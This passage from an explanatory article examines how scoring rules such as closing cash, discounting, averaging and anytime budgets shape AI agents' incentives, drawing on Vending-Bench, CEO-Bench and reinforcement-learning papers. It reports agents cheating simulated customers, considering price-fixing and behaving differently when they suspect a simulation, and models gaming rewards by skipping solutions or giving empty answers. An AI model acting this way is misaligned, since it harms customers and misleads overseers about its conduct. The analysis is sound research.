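Earlier training could still have contributed. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) said that Anthropic's published report on Opus 4.8 describes removing a part of training meant to build business skills. If so, earlier Claude models may have learned habits from other business tasks before the evaluation, though nobody outside Anthropic can easily check which ones.

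The wording of the instructions may matter too. A summary page titled *Andon Labs* quotes an Arena prompt telling Claude Mythos Preview that agents that earned too little would be shut down. A model might behave differently if told that both profit and honest dealing mattered.

The cheating in these runs is more likely due to a score that counts only money, combined with a simulation in which cheating customers costs almost nothing, than to terminal scoring itself. Closing cash ranks agents by their total cash flow, and refusing a refund would also raise an average of daily cash flow or a discounted sum. None of these tests isolated the effect of the aggregation rule, which would require running the same model in the same simulation under several rules.

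### Did the models know that the customers were simulated?

There is good evidence that some agents recognised or suspected that they were in a simulation. In one run, Fable 5 considered skipping a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.8 sometimes turned down collusion because it suspected that the simulation would punish it, whereas an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had cited ethics. Petersson accepts that models behave differently when they recognise a simulation. Someone who lies in a board game isn't necessarily dishonest at work, and a model that withholds $3.50 from a simulated customer might likewise be honest with a real one.

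But the models' behaviour can't be fully explained by a belief that nothing in the simulation mattered. Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", and later in the same run considered proposing it under the name of market stabilisation. It also refused to commit insurance fraud when Andon Labs tried to get it to, and it would have had no reason to refuse if it thought nothing in the simulation mattered. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits may depend more on how easily someone could detect an act than on how much harm the act would do.

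Real businesses avoid the problem, and Andon Labs has put agents in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. But these businesses are hard to learn from for a different reason, which is that nobody can run the same café twice. GPT-5.5 replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro at the café after the opening publicity had faded, so the two models faced different conditions.

### What the leftovers are worth

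The first version of Vending-Bench counts the agent's cash, any cash still in the machine, and unsold products at their wholesale price. The credit for unsold products is a simple form of terminal value. The second version counts only money, so products left unsold on the last day add nothing to the score.

This changes when an agent should stop buying. Suppose a can costs $1 and sells for $2, and the chance of selling it before the close is p. The expected gain from ordering one more can is:

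- First version: 2p + (1 − p) − 1 = p
- Second version: 2p − 1

Under the first rule, the expected score never falls when the agent orders another can. Under the second, it rises only if the can is more likely than not to sell in time. As the year ends, an agent that maximises the second score should stop ordering and sell what it has left, even at a loss, because ten cents for a can is better than nothing. This would leave the machine empty for an operator who planned to open it again the next morning.

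However, the first rule can reward hoarding. In the Vending-Bench run with the highest net worth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept building up stock and ordered new products when it could have refilled the machine from storage. Backlund and Petersson see this as a degree of mismanagement. The run would not have made a profit if only cash had counted, because it ended with no more than the $500 it started with. Only one of the ten runs by the two best models ended with more cash than it started with.

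The wholesale price is a crude estimate of what stock is worth. It overvalues a pile of drinks that would take three years to sell and undervalues a popular snack that will sell tomorrow at twice that price. The expected future profit from the stock would be a better terminal value, but the evaluator would then have to forecast what happens after the window closes.

No published Vending-Bench run appears to show an agent selling down its stock because the year was about to end. Opus 4.8 kept notes with names like "endgame_plan" and often left its machine mostly empty, but Andon Labs lists both as signs of poor management and does not link the empty machine to the end of the year.

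CEO-Bench comes closer, with customers in place of stock. Subscribers who remain on day 500 add nothing to the score, however much they would have paid later. In GPT-5.6 Sol's best run, its customer base shrank gradually to zero by day 420. Opus 4.8 lost all its customers around the middle of the simulation, after switching from growth to what Chen and colleagues call harvesting. They did not test whether the end date caused either decline. Both declines happened early for an endgame effect, since a monthly subscriber is still worth having with 80 days left. Growing competition may have made customers too expensive to keep.

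Fable 5 kept its customers into the final week, but a forecasting script it wrote on day 469 suggests that it planned to cut spending near the end. The script sets weekly spending on operations at $35,000 for week 68, then lowers it to $14,000 for week 71 and $7,000 for week 72, which the end of the simulation cuts short. Better support helps keep customers, so cutting it makes sense once departures would come too late to affect the score. This is a plan from a single run, not a controlled test.

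The same script also shows how hard it is to value what remains. It lists 7,061 subscribers who were due to pay about $1.18 million over roughly the next month. Its central forecast for the following week was a gain of about $8,500, because serving those customers cost nearly as much as they paid. A terminal value based on revenue would have added more than a million dollars to Fable 5's score, while one based on expected profit would have added very little.

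## Does discounting make agents faster or short-sighted?

An agent's closing balance is the same whether it earned the money in March or in December. Most language-model training also ignores timing, because it sets the discount factor γ to 1. But each token takes time and money, so several teams have tried setting γ a little below 1. Some got models that reached the same answers sooner, while others got models that dropped promising approaches or skipped steps that hard tasks needed.

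### What a small discount rewards

When γ is below 1, a correct answer on step T is worth γᵀ⁻¹, and a wrong answer is worth 0 whenever it comes. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Alex Ayoub and colleagues show that, for γ close to 1, this gives

discounted score ≈ p × (1 − (1−γ)(L−1))

where p is the chance of success and L is the mean length of the successful runs. At γ = 1, only p matters. Just below 1, p still matters most, but the policy with shorter successful runs wins a tie. Above the critical discount factor, the best policy therefore has the highest available chance of success and, among policies with that chance, the shortest successful runs.

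At lower values of γ, speed can outweigh success. A hasty agent that succeeds 70% of the time and takes 50 steps can earn a higher discounted return than a careful one that succeeds 90% of the time and takes 200.

| γ | Careful agent | Hasty agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| 0.998 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 0.999 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The two agents tie when 0.9γ¹⁹⁹ = 0.7γ⁴⁹, which gives a γ of about 0.9983 and an effective horizon of about 600 steps. So with an effective horizon of 400 steps, twice as long as the careful agent needs, the hasty agent would still score higher.

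The approximate formula gives a tie at about 0.9986 instead. Its error is at most (H−1)(H−2)/2 × (1−γ)², where H is the longest run allowed. With H at 200 and γ at 0.9983, the error is less than 0.06. With H at 2,048 tokens and γ at 0.999, the bound is about 2, which is useless for a score between 0 and 1. For long responses, it is therefore safer to calculate γᵀ⁻¹ directly.

Under the exact version, n extra steps are worthwhile only if they multiply the chance of success by at least 1/γⁿ. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of success and could spend ten more steps checking its work. At γ = 0.995, the checks have to raise that chance to about 63%. At γ = 0.95, they would have to raise it to just over 100%, so ten steps of checking could never be worthwhile.

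### Shorter reasoning at the same accuracy

Ayoub and colleagues trained four open models on mathematics problems, with and without discounting. The table shows results for three of the models. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH and OLYMPIAD contain competition problems.

| Model and test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, γ < 1 | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, γ < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
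| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, OLYMPIAD | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

Responses were 13% to 33% shorter in these five cases, and accuracy hardly changed except for a drop of about one point for Phi-4. Accuracy rose on some other tests. For instance, Phi-4 went from 51% to 61% on AMC 2023, but that test has only 40 problems, so a ten-point gain is equivalent to four problems.

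The results partly reflect how Ayoub and colleagues chose γ. They tried several values, kept those that matched or beat undiscounted accuracy on the training problems, and picked the one with the shortest responses. The results therefore show that some discount could shorten the reasoning with little or no loss of accuracy, but not that every discount would. When they varied γ for another model, Qwen3 1.7B, lower values reliably shortened responses but could also reduce accuracy.

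In the main experiments, they discounted only the reasoning tokens. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5 to 1 point, because the model sometimes left out required formatting tags or dropped zeros from long numbers. They also warn that a model that changes too fast under discounting can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. To slow the change, they penalised the model for moving too far from a recent copy of itself.

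Training can shorten responses without any discount, so a comparison with γ = 1 is essential. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) gave two reasoning models extra training on eight mathematics problems. Across four tests, the smaller model's average response fell from 6,848 tokens to 3,119, and the larger model's from 5,249 to 3,149. Average accuracy rose slightly, but only because of large gains on a multiple-choice science test. On the three mathematics tests, both models lost between one and about three points.

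Fatemi and colleagues trace the shortening to PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common training method that uses a second network's predictions to assign credit. Its λ setting, often 0.95, makes the final reward count for less at tokens far from the end, much as γ does. PPO then averages over all the tokens in a response. As a result, even when the reward itself does not depend on length, PPO reinforces short correct responses more strongly than long ones and penalises long wrong responses less than short ones.

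### Learning binary search

Discounting had a clearly good effect in a guessing game. In *GEM*, Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to find a hidden number from 1 to 50. After each guess, the model is told whether the number is higher or lower. Without discounting (γ = 1), trying the numbers one by one earns as much as halving the range each time, if both methods finish before the turn limit. With lower values of γ, the model learned to use fewer turns, approaching the figure of about 5.6 that Liu and colleagues give for binary search (the base-2 logarithm of 50). Speed and success don't conflict in this game, because halving the range is both the fastest method and the one least likely to run out of turns.

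Liu and colleagues argue that a γ below 1 doesn't fit GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method that compares each run's score with the average of several runs at the same task. To judge a single turn this way, trainers would need several continuations from that turn, then several more from each turn after it, so the number of runs would grow exponentially. Trainers usually treat the whole interaction as one action with one score instead, which leaves no later step to discount. Teams that wanted quick agents have tuned the maximum number of turns. Liu and colleagues instead calculated a discounted return for each turn and compared it with the returns from all the other turns in the batch.

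A trainer can still use discounting with GRPO by multiplying the final reward by γ once per step. Ayoub and colleagues did this with reasoning tokens as the steps. But GRPO normally divides the differences between scores by their standard deviation, so when every run succeeds, a tiny discount can favor short runs as strongly as a larger one. Suppose all four runs in a group are correct, two after 100 tokens and two after 200. At γ = 0.999 they score about 0.90 and 0.82, and after the division the short runs get about +1 and the long ones about −1. At γ = 0.99999 the scores differ by only 0.001, but the division again gives about +1 and −1. Once some of the shorter runs fail, the differences in score come mainly from whether the answers are right.

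### Fewer turns and fewer finished tasks

In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that discounting did much more harm. They trained agents in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps where a typical task is to move one alarm and switch off the others. Automatic checks decide whether the agent has finished the task. The training method reruns these checks after every turn and rewards the agent for each additional check that passes, with a further reward for completing the task. The table shows the percentage of test tasks that Qwen3.5 models completed after training with and without a per-turn discount, averaged over three training runs.

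| Model size | γ = 0.95 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 68.5% | 71.5% |
| 9B | 68.2% | 78.2% |
| 35B | 65.1% | 78.7% |

Discounting also hurt GiGPO, another method that Ma and colleagues tested with the same progress rewards. With the 4B model, GiGPO completed about as many tasks at γ = 0.95 as at γ = 1, but its completion rate was 5.5 points lower with the 9B model and 17 points lower with the 35B model.

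Ma and colleagues attribute the losses to what they call a length tax. An extra turn that changes nothing in the apps delays all later rewards by a turn. Each earlier turn then loses 1−γ of the credit it would have received for those rewards, or 5% at γ = 0.95. The reduction is the same whether the extra turn repeats a failed search or reads the instructions for an unfamiliar app. They checked the effect in groups of training runs where every run had succeeded. At γ = 0.95, the shortest run had the highest average credit in more than 90% of the groups. When they recalculated the credit for the same runs at γ = 1, that share was between 5% and 16%.

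The trained agents did take fewer turns. For the 9B model, the results by task difficulty were:

| Tasks | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| Medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| Hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that discounting removed steps that medium and hard tasks require. The results on hard tasks fit that conclusion, since the agent used seven fewer turns and its success rate halved. But the 9B model also lost almost seven points on easy tasks, so the harm wasn't limited to long tasks.

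In another variant, Ma and colleagues discounted only when every run in a group had succeeded. Scores did not drop at 4B but fell by more than four points at both 9B and 35B. One possible reason is that some turns are unnecessary on training tasks but necessary on test tasks. For example, reading an app's instructions wastes a turn unless the agent would have guessed wrong without them.

These experiments do not isolate the effect of discounting a score, because the method adds credit for the whole run to credit for each turn and discounts only the per-turn credit. At γ = 0.95 the two kinds of credit therefore conflict, which may cause some of the damage.

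A much milder discount did little harm in Chen, Qiao and colleagues' *IterResearch* (2025), an agent that answers difficult questions by searching the web and updating a running report. With γ at 0.995 per turn, it used 18.0 turns on average, compared with 19.1 when trained without a discount. Its average accuracy over six tests was 49.1% with the discount and 48.3% without it. The model used 16.5 turns before either kind of reinforcement learning, so both made it take more turns, and the discount limited the increase.

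The discount also didn't teach the IterResearch agent to stop at a fixed length. It trained with a limit of 32 turns, but when Chen and colleagues raised the limit to 2,048 on a set of hard web-search questions, the agent used about 80 turns on average.

### Giving up too soon

Discounting can also make an agent short-sighted in how it reasons, rather than just making it do less. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) took a Llama-3.1-8B model that had already learned from another model's long reasoning and trained it further with a separate γ for each kind of reward. When they lowered the γ on correctness, the model switched approaches more often and quickly gave up on any that didn't seem to lead straight to an answer. They measured the switching by counting how often the model wrote "alternatively".

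Their paper's appendix shows how much this lowered accuracy. Here γ applies to each token, and the first row gives the model's accuracy before reinforcement learning.

| γ on correctness | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.4% | 3.5% | 20.6% | 32.4% |
| 1 | 57.8% | 3.8% | 24.5% | 33.3% |
| 0.999 | 55.2% | 1.7% | 18.5% | 32.0% |
| 0.99 | 47.9% | 0.2% | 15.6% | 25.5% |

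Training with γ = 0.99 made the model worse on all four tests. Even with γ = 0.999, the model improved only on MATH-500, the test closest to its training problems. Yeo and colleagues suggest that only a relatively small number of tokens just before a correct answer received much reward, so the model undervalued the steps that led up to them. The arithmetic supports this, since at γ = 0.99 a token 500 tokens before the answer gets less than 1% of the last token's credit.

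This uneven credit comes from the training algorithm and isn't required by the discounted score. A success on step T adds γᵀ⁻¹ to the score. Every step in the run helped produce that success, so an exact update would weight them all by γᵀ⁻¹. Many algorithms, including the version of PPO that Yeo and colleagues used, instead weight step t by γᵀ⁻ᵗ, which gives the last step full weight and the early steps very little. GRPO with a discounted final score, as in the experiments by Ayoub and colleagues, gives every token in a run the same credit, so a shorter run gains an advantage and its early steps get as much credit as its last.

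This difference may help explain why one team got faster reasoning and the other restless reasoning, but response length and the choice of γ may also have contributed. Responses averaged fewer than 1,300 tokens in the experiments by Ayoub and colleagues, while Yeo and colleagues allowed more than 16,000 in their tests. Ayoub and colleagues also rejected any γ that reduced accuracy in training. Nobody seems to have compared the two ways of assigning credit with the same model, tasks and γ.

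A short horizon did help with one kind of reward, a penalty for repetition. Yeo and colleagues kept γ at 1 for correctness, and found that lowering it from 1 to 0.999 for the repetition penalty raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 55.7% to 58.0%. Repetition comes mostly from the tokens that repeat a phrase, so there is little reason to spread the penalty over reasoning a thousand tokens earlier.

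### A fixed cost per step

Trainers can also encourage speed by subtracting a fixed cost, c, for every step. Ayoub and colleagues describe a small cost per step as equivalent to discounting. The two do favour the same policies when every run succeeds, but they treat failure differently. With a reward of 1 for success, the expected score is

p − c × (mean length of all runs)

With discounting, a run's length affects its score only if the run succeeds, because a failure scores 0 whether it takes 5 steps or 500. A fixed penalty per step also lowers the score of failed runs, so an agent can improve its score by stopping early when it is likely to fail.

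Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of success if it works for another 100 steps. With a penalty of 0.005 per step, continuing is worth 0.4 − 0.5, or −0.1, so the agent should stop. With γ at 0.995 and no penalty, continuing is worth about 0.24 and stopping is worth 0, so the agent should continue.

The operator may want the agent to stop, since failed runs also use computing time. The risk that an agent learns to give up too soon is greatest early in training, when success is rare. If success is worth 1 and the agent succeeds once in 1,000 runs, its average reward is 0.001 per run, but a penalty of 0.001 per step takes away 0.05 over 50 steps. Quitting immediately then scores better than trying, and an agent that learns to quit may never get the successes that would have taught it to keep trying.

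Fatemi and colleagues observed something similar without a fixed penalty. They used GRPO to train a small reasoning model on four olympiad problems it couldn't solve. Every run scored 0, so the only training signal was the standard penalty for drifting from the original model. The responses quickly shrank to fewer than 80 tokens, probably because shorter responses incur less of this penalty. When they trained the same model with PPO on four problems it consistently failed, scoring each failure −0.5, the responses grew longer.

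Discounting rewards speed only when the agent expects a good outcome at the end of the run. If failure carries a penalty, discounting can give the agent a reason to stall. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1 counts for about 0.91 on step 10 but only 0.05 on step 300, so an agent that expects to fail should delay the end of the run for as long as it can.

### When a discount removes necessary work

The harm from discounting seems to depend partly on how the discount's effective horizon compares with the length of the work. The last column of this table gives the difference in accuracy compared with training at γ = 1.

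| Experiment | γ | Effective horizon | Length of runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *IterResearch* | 0.995 per turn | 200 turns | About 19 turns | +0.8 points |
| *ProCredit*, 9B | 0.95 per turn | 20 turns | 16 to 31 turns | −10 points |
| Yeo and colleagues, MATH-500 | 0.999 per token | 1,000 tokens | Up to 16,384 tokens | −2.6 points |
| Yeo and colleagues, MATH-500 | 0.99 per token | 100 tokens | Up to 16,384 tokens | −9.9 points |

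The discount that did no overall harm had a horizon about ten times longer than a typical run. In the other experiments, many runs were probably as long as the horizon or longer. The tasks and algorithms differ too much for this comparison to give a precise rule, but it shows why a γ that works in one setting may be far too low in another. It also matters whether γ applies per token or per turn. If each turn contains 500 tokens, a γ of 0.999 per token comes to about 0.61 per turn, which is a much steeper discount than 0.95 per turn.

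Discounting can do harm even with a long horizon if slower methods are more reliable. It removes waste when the shorter method works at least as well, as with binary search or skipping a search the agent has already made. But it also removes necessary steps if they raise the chance of success by less than the break-even rule requires. Checks and background reading are especially likely to be dropped, because they delay every run and change the result of only a few.

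Average accuracy can hide this loss. The IterResearch agent did slightly better overall with discounting, but its accuracy on BrowseComp, the test that needed the most searching, fell from 38.3% to 37.3%. That drop is small enough to be noise, but any harm from discounting is most likely to show up first on the hardest and longest tasks.

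## Does scoring an agent throughout make it put its effort first?

A discount gives early rewards extra weight on purpose. A plain average weights every day equally, but it can still favour early progress if the evaluator scores how good things are each day. An improvement on the first day of a ten-day window raises quality on all ten days, while the same improvement on the last day raises it on only one. If quality starts at zero, improvements last, and gₖ is the improvement on day k of an n-day window, then

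average quality = (n × g₁ + (n−1) × g₂ + … + 1 × gₙ) / n

A lasting one-point gain raises a ten-day average by 1 if it comes on day 1 and by 0.1 if it comes on day 10. Under terminal scoring, it raises the score by 1 in both cases.

The effect disappears if the evaluator credits each improvement once, when it occurs. The improvements add up to the final level, so scoring their undiscounted sum is equivalent to scoring only the final level. Averaging daily cash flow would therefore change nothing in the vending simulations, whereas averaging the daily bank balance would favour money earned early in the year.

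Whether an agent should also work harder early on depends on the penalty for effort. If there is no penalty, the agent should work as hard as it can every day under either rule. Suppose instead that each unit of effort adds one unit of quality, and that e units in a day carry a penalty of e²/2. The best plan under terminal scoring is one unit of effort every day. Under averaging, it is 1 unit on day 1, 0.9 on day 2, and so on down to 0.1 on day 10. Averaging therefore leaves effort on day 1 unchanged and reduces it on every later day, which lowers final quality from 10 to 5.5. Making the score larger relative to the penalty would raise effort on every day, but day 1 would still get ten times as much as day 10.

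Averaging also rewards early gains rather than early effort. Plan B's rebuild took a lot of work in the first five days, but the plan still had the lowest ten-day average of the three.

### Stopping the agent at a random point

*Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of scoring throughout. It trains a small model on mathematical reasoning with a method called AnytimeReasoner. The trainer draws a thinking budget (a maximum number of reasoning tokens) at random, cuts off the model's reasoning there, and makes it answer from what it has so far. The model isn't given the budget in advance, so it has to be ready to answer at any point. As with a random closing date, if all budgets are equally likely, the expected score is an average over the window, so the best policy has the largest area under the curve of accuracy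 against budget.

Qi and colleagues cut every chain of reasoning at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. At each cut, the model wrote four short answers, and the share that were correct was the score for that budget. They weighted the four scores in one of three ways. The table shows the weighted score of a chain whose answers become correct by a given cut and stay correct.

| Correct by | Full budget only | Weight proportional to budget | Equal weights |
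|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4,000 tokens | 1 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| 6,000 tokens | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 8,000 tokens | 1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

They compared these versions with ordinary GRPO, which scores only the final answer. "Anytime accuracy" is accuracy averaged over 32 budgets of up to 8,000 tokens. Both columns are averages over five mathematics tests.

| Training | Accuracy at full budget | Anytime accuracy |
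|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 39.8% |
| GRPO | 50.7% | 43.0% |
| AnytimeReasoner, full budget only | 52.7% | 44.9% |
| AnytimeReasoner, proportional weights | 52.6% | 45.6% |
| AnytimeReasoner, equal weights | 52.5% | 46.0% |

With equal weights, anytime accuracy was 3 points higher than with GRPO. But the version that scored the thinking only at the full budget was also 1.9 points higher than GRPO. All three versions trained the model to write good answers from unfinished reasoning and used a less noisy method of assigning credit. So most of the gain came from better early answers, without any reward for thinking that is useful early.

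The other 1.1 points are better evidence that the score moved useful reasoning earlier, because only the weights on the thinking changed. Anytime accuracy also rises in the expected order. It is lowest when only the full budget is scored, higher with proportional weights, and highest with equal weights. Still, the differences are small enough that variation between training runs could explain part of them.

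A separate experiment by Qi and colleagues strengthens the case somewhat. They changed only the score for the thinking, using proportional weights, and kept GRPO's way of training the answers and its usual method for reducing noise. Accuracy improved at both small and full budgets, and the model's reasoning became clearly shorter even when it had all 8,000 tokens. That suggests it was reaching its answers sooner, not just guessing better when interrupted. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so it can't work harder at the start and can only get to the useful steps sooner.

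### Changing how the budgets are drawn

Rahman, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking*, argue that the mix of budgets should change as the model learns. Their method, BACR, sorts problems into difficulty groups and adjusts each group's average budget according to how often the model solves its problems. During training, the average for easy problems fell from about 1,500 tokens to 600, while the average for hard ones first rose to about 2,500. They also reran GRPO and AnytimeReasoner on a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with these results on the MATH test:

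| Method | 512 tokens | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 44.2% | 53.6% | 62.4% | 68.7% |
| AnytimeReasoner | 48.6% | 58.2% | 66.3% | 70.1% |
| BACR | 52.7% | 61.5% | 68.9% | 71.8% |

AnytimeReasoner led GRPO by 4.4 points at the smallest budget and by 1.4 at the largest, as one would expect from training on early answers.

The changing budgets account for little of BACR's further lead, though. At 1,024 tokens, telling the model its budget added 1.6 points, and changing the mix of budgets added another 0.6. The standard error of accuracy on that 5,000-problem test is about 0.7 points, so the 0.6 could be noise. Rahman and colleagues also write that BACR with 1,024 tokens surpasses GRPO with 2,048, but they report 61.5% for BACR and 62.4% for GRPO.

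Telling the agent its budget also changes the incentive. An agent that knows it has 8,000 tokens can explore for 7,900 and then answer, as long as it is scored only at the end. Terminal scoring over windows of different lengths therefore teaches the agent to fit its work to the window. BACR combines this with scoring along the way, by stating the budget and also scoring some earlier cuts.

*One Policy, Any Budget* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) took the same approach with an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia on a budget of a set number of searches. Training started with a budget of five searches and lowered it to one, and the agent was told how many it had left as it went. After that, the agent was told only the total, and training mostly used the budgets at which it was least accurate. Correct answers earned a bonus if they left searches unused. The bonus was smaller on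 questions the agent usually got wrong, so that it wouldn't search too little on hard ones.

The trained agent could use larger search budgets than any it had in training. On one set of questions, its accuracy rose from about 40% with five searches to about 42% with eight, while the strongest rival levelled off at around 37%. Removing the bonus for unused searches lowered accuracy on another test from 37.5% to 34.8%, and correct answers per search from 0.34 to 0.23. These results show how well the agent paced and saved its searches, but not whether it made the most useful ones first.

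### What early answers cost at the end

In the AnytimeReasoner experiments, rewarding early answers barely lowered the score at the full budget, which was 52.5% with equal weights and 52.7% when only the full budget counted. Both beat GRPO. One likely reason is that intermediate scores give more information about which tokens helped. If a chain first produces a correct answer between 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, GRPO credits all of its tokens equally, whereas AnytimeReasoner gives less credit to the tokens after 6,000.

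Qi and colleagues also argue that raising the anytime score should raise the final score, because the anytime score can't exceed the final one if the model always extracts the best available answer from its reasoning. This doesn't follow. Suppose a quick method is right 60% of the time by 2,000 tokens and never improves, while a careful one is right 90% of the time but needs 6,000 tokens to produce an answer. With equal weights, the quick method scores 0.6 and the careful one 0.45, so switching to the quick method raises the anytime score and lowers final accuracy by 30 points. With weights proportional to the budget, the careful method scores slightly higher, 0.63 to 0.6. The loss in the experiments was small for those problems and that model, but this may not hold for a task with a slow but much better method.

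How much reasoning can be shortened varies by task. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained many versions of three small models with different pressures on length. Accuracy often peaked at a middle length. On AIME 2024, the best version of one model scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens, while a version with no length penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. But on AIME 2025, the hardest of their mathematics tests, accuracy kept rising with length for two of the models, in one case from 27.4% to 35.6%.

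The best reasoning length also depends on how the operator uses the answers. Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem and found that longer reasoning kept making the most common answer more accurate, even where the average accuracy of single answers had stopped improving. Individual answers varied more, but they were centred on a better answer. An operator who takes a vote among many runs may therefore lose more from early stopping than one who uses a single run.

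Final scores can hide large differences in the quality of earlier answers. In *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data*, Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning of already trained models at budgets of 100 to 800 tokens on a trip-planning task, and measured the share of requirements each plan met. At the largest budget, Grok-3 scored 74.7% and Llama-3.3-70B scored 71.5%, but on average across the budgets, Grok-3 scored 66.8% and Llama-3.3-70B scored 73.6%.

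Showing Grok-3 examples of its own better and worse reasoning at each length then raised its average to 76.0% and its final score to 90.2%. This changed only the prompt, with no training or new scoring rule, so a model can give better early answers without any incentive to do so.

Zhang and colleagues also propose an "Anytime Index", which is the area under a curve of the best score so far, divided by the largest area that the best method's top score would allow. Because it uses the best score so far, the index does not reflect any later decline. On a set of hard science questions, GPT-oss-20B averaged 43.5% across the budgets and only 28.4% at the largest one, yet its index was 58.2 out of 100. The index is reasonable if someone can recognise and keep the best earlier answer, but the plain average is more informative if the operator receives only the latest one.

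### When the agent decides how long to run

If the agent can end its own run and its score is the sum of its step rewards, it should continue whenever it expects the remaining rewards to total more than zero. A reward of 1 for every step, even a useless one, therefore makes stalling worthwhile, while a reward of −1 is a fixed penalty per step.

This effect can be strong enough for an agent to learn a task from the sign of the reward alone, according to the documentation of imitation, a software library for training agents from examples or human feedback. In CartPole, a standard test, the run ends when a pole balanced on a cart falls over, so any constant positive reward favours keeping the pole up. In MountainCar, the run ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, so any constant negative reward favours getting there fast. One imitation method reached a third of expert performance without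 seeing any expert demonstrations. The documentation recommends runs of fixed length so that a lucky choice of sign isn't mistaken for learning.

Averages don't have this problem, because adding a constant to every step's reward changes every run's average by the same amount. But they reward stopping early after a good start. An agent that scores 9 on its first job and expects 6 on each later one maximizes its average by stopping after the first, even though every further job is useful. Continuing raises the average only if the remaining rewards have a higher mean than those so far. Dividing by the number of steps allowed, instead of the number taken, removes this incentive, because runs then rank as they would by total.

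### Long wrong answers

GRPO penalises long wrong answers less than short ones, the same length bias that Fatemi and colleagues found in PPO. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that GRPO divides each response's contribution to the update by its length. If a wrong answer gets a penalty of 1, each token is penalised by 0.01 in a 100-token answer but only 0.001 in a 1,000-token answer.

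Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, drops GRPO's division by length and its division by the standard deviation of the scores. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model both ways, responses under GRPO kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter on the tests, with similar accuracy. Because Dr. GRPO makes both changes at once, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length, but the direction of the result is consistent with the arithmetic.

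Other results are consistent with this. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a model trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct ones. Nohara and colleagues found that dividing by each response's length left one base model's wrong answers much longer than its right ones. That model's responses to the same problem varied a lot in length, while training was stable on a model whose responses varied less.

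This is nearly the opposite of front-loading, since the extra effort goes into runs that are already failing. It also affects how to interpret the AnytimeReasoner results, because a comparison with uncorrected GRPO could have made the new method's reasoning look short. Qi and colleagues avoided this problem by applying Dr. GRPO's corrections to the GRPO runs they compared against.

### Adding up scores for each step

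Scoring throughout can also mean judging each step of the reasoning. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a model to rate whether each step in a mathematical solution was correct, then used the ratings as rewards. Under the usual rule, a step's credit is the sum of the ratings from that step onwards. Opening remarks about how to approach the problem rated well, whereas attempts to solve it risked a low rating, so the model being trained learned to write the remarks and skip the solution. Training collapsed by update 25, and by update 80 average accuracy on five tests had fallen from 39.5% before training to around 30%.

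One remedy is to score a response by its weakest step. Under a sum, each extra step with a positive rating raises the score, which rewards padding. Under the minimum, an extra step can lower the score but never raise it. With the same ratings, training on the minimum reached 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from training on final answers alone, and needed only about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on one test.

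Averaging over steps caused a different problem. When Cheng and colleagues used a per-step average as the baseline for comparing responses, those with more steps were penalized, and the model eventually wrote everything as one very long step. With the minimum, the model began giving empty or irrelevant responses, such as "Thank you", from about update 270, and the rating model scored them highly. A response with almost no steps has few chances to contain a bad one. Checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems prevented this collapse and raised accuracy to 53.3%.

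The model that skipped its solutions put its effort into the early part of the task, but only because that part was easy to score well on. Rewards along the way help if they track real progress. AnytimeReasoner has an advantage because it checks answers at each cut, so an impressive opening with no answer gets no reward.

### Partial credit at the end of a run

Some benchmarks give credit for parts of a task without scoring the agent throughout. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, set agents 46 long computing tasks, such as reproducing experiments and repairing data pipelines, usually with a 90-minute limit. Each task has several subtasks, and the score is

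R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where r is the score on a subtask, from 0 to 1, and w is its weight. The weights are equal by default, with more on the final goal for some tasks. A run passes if R is at least 0.95.

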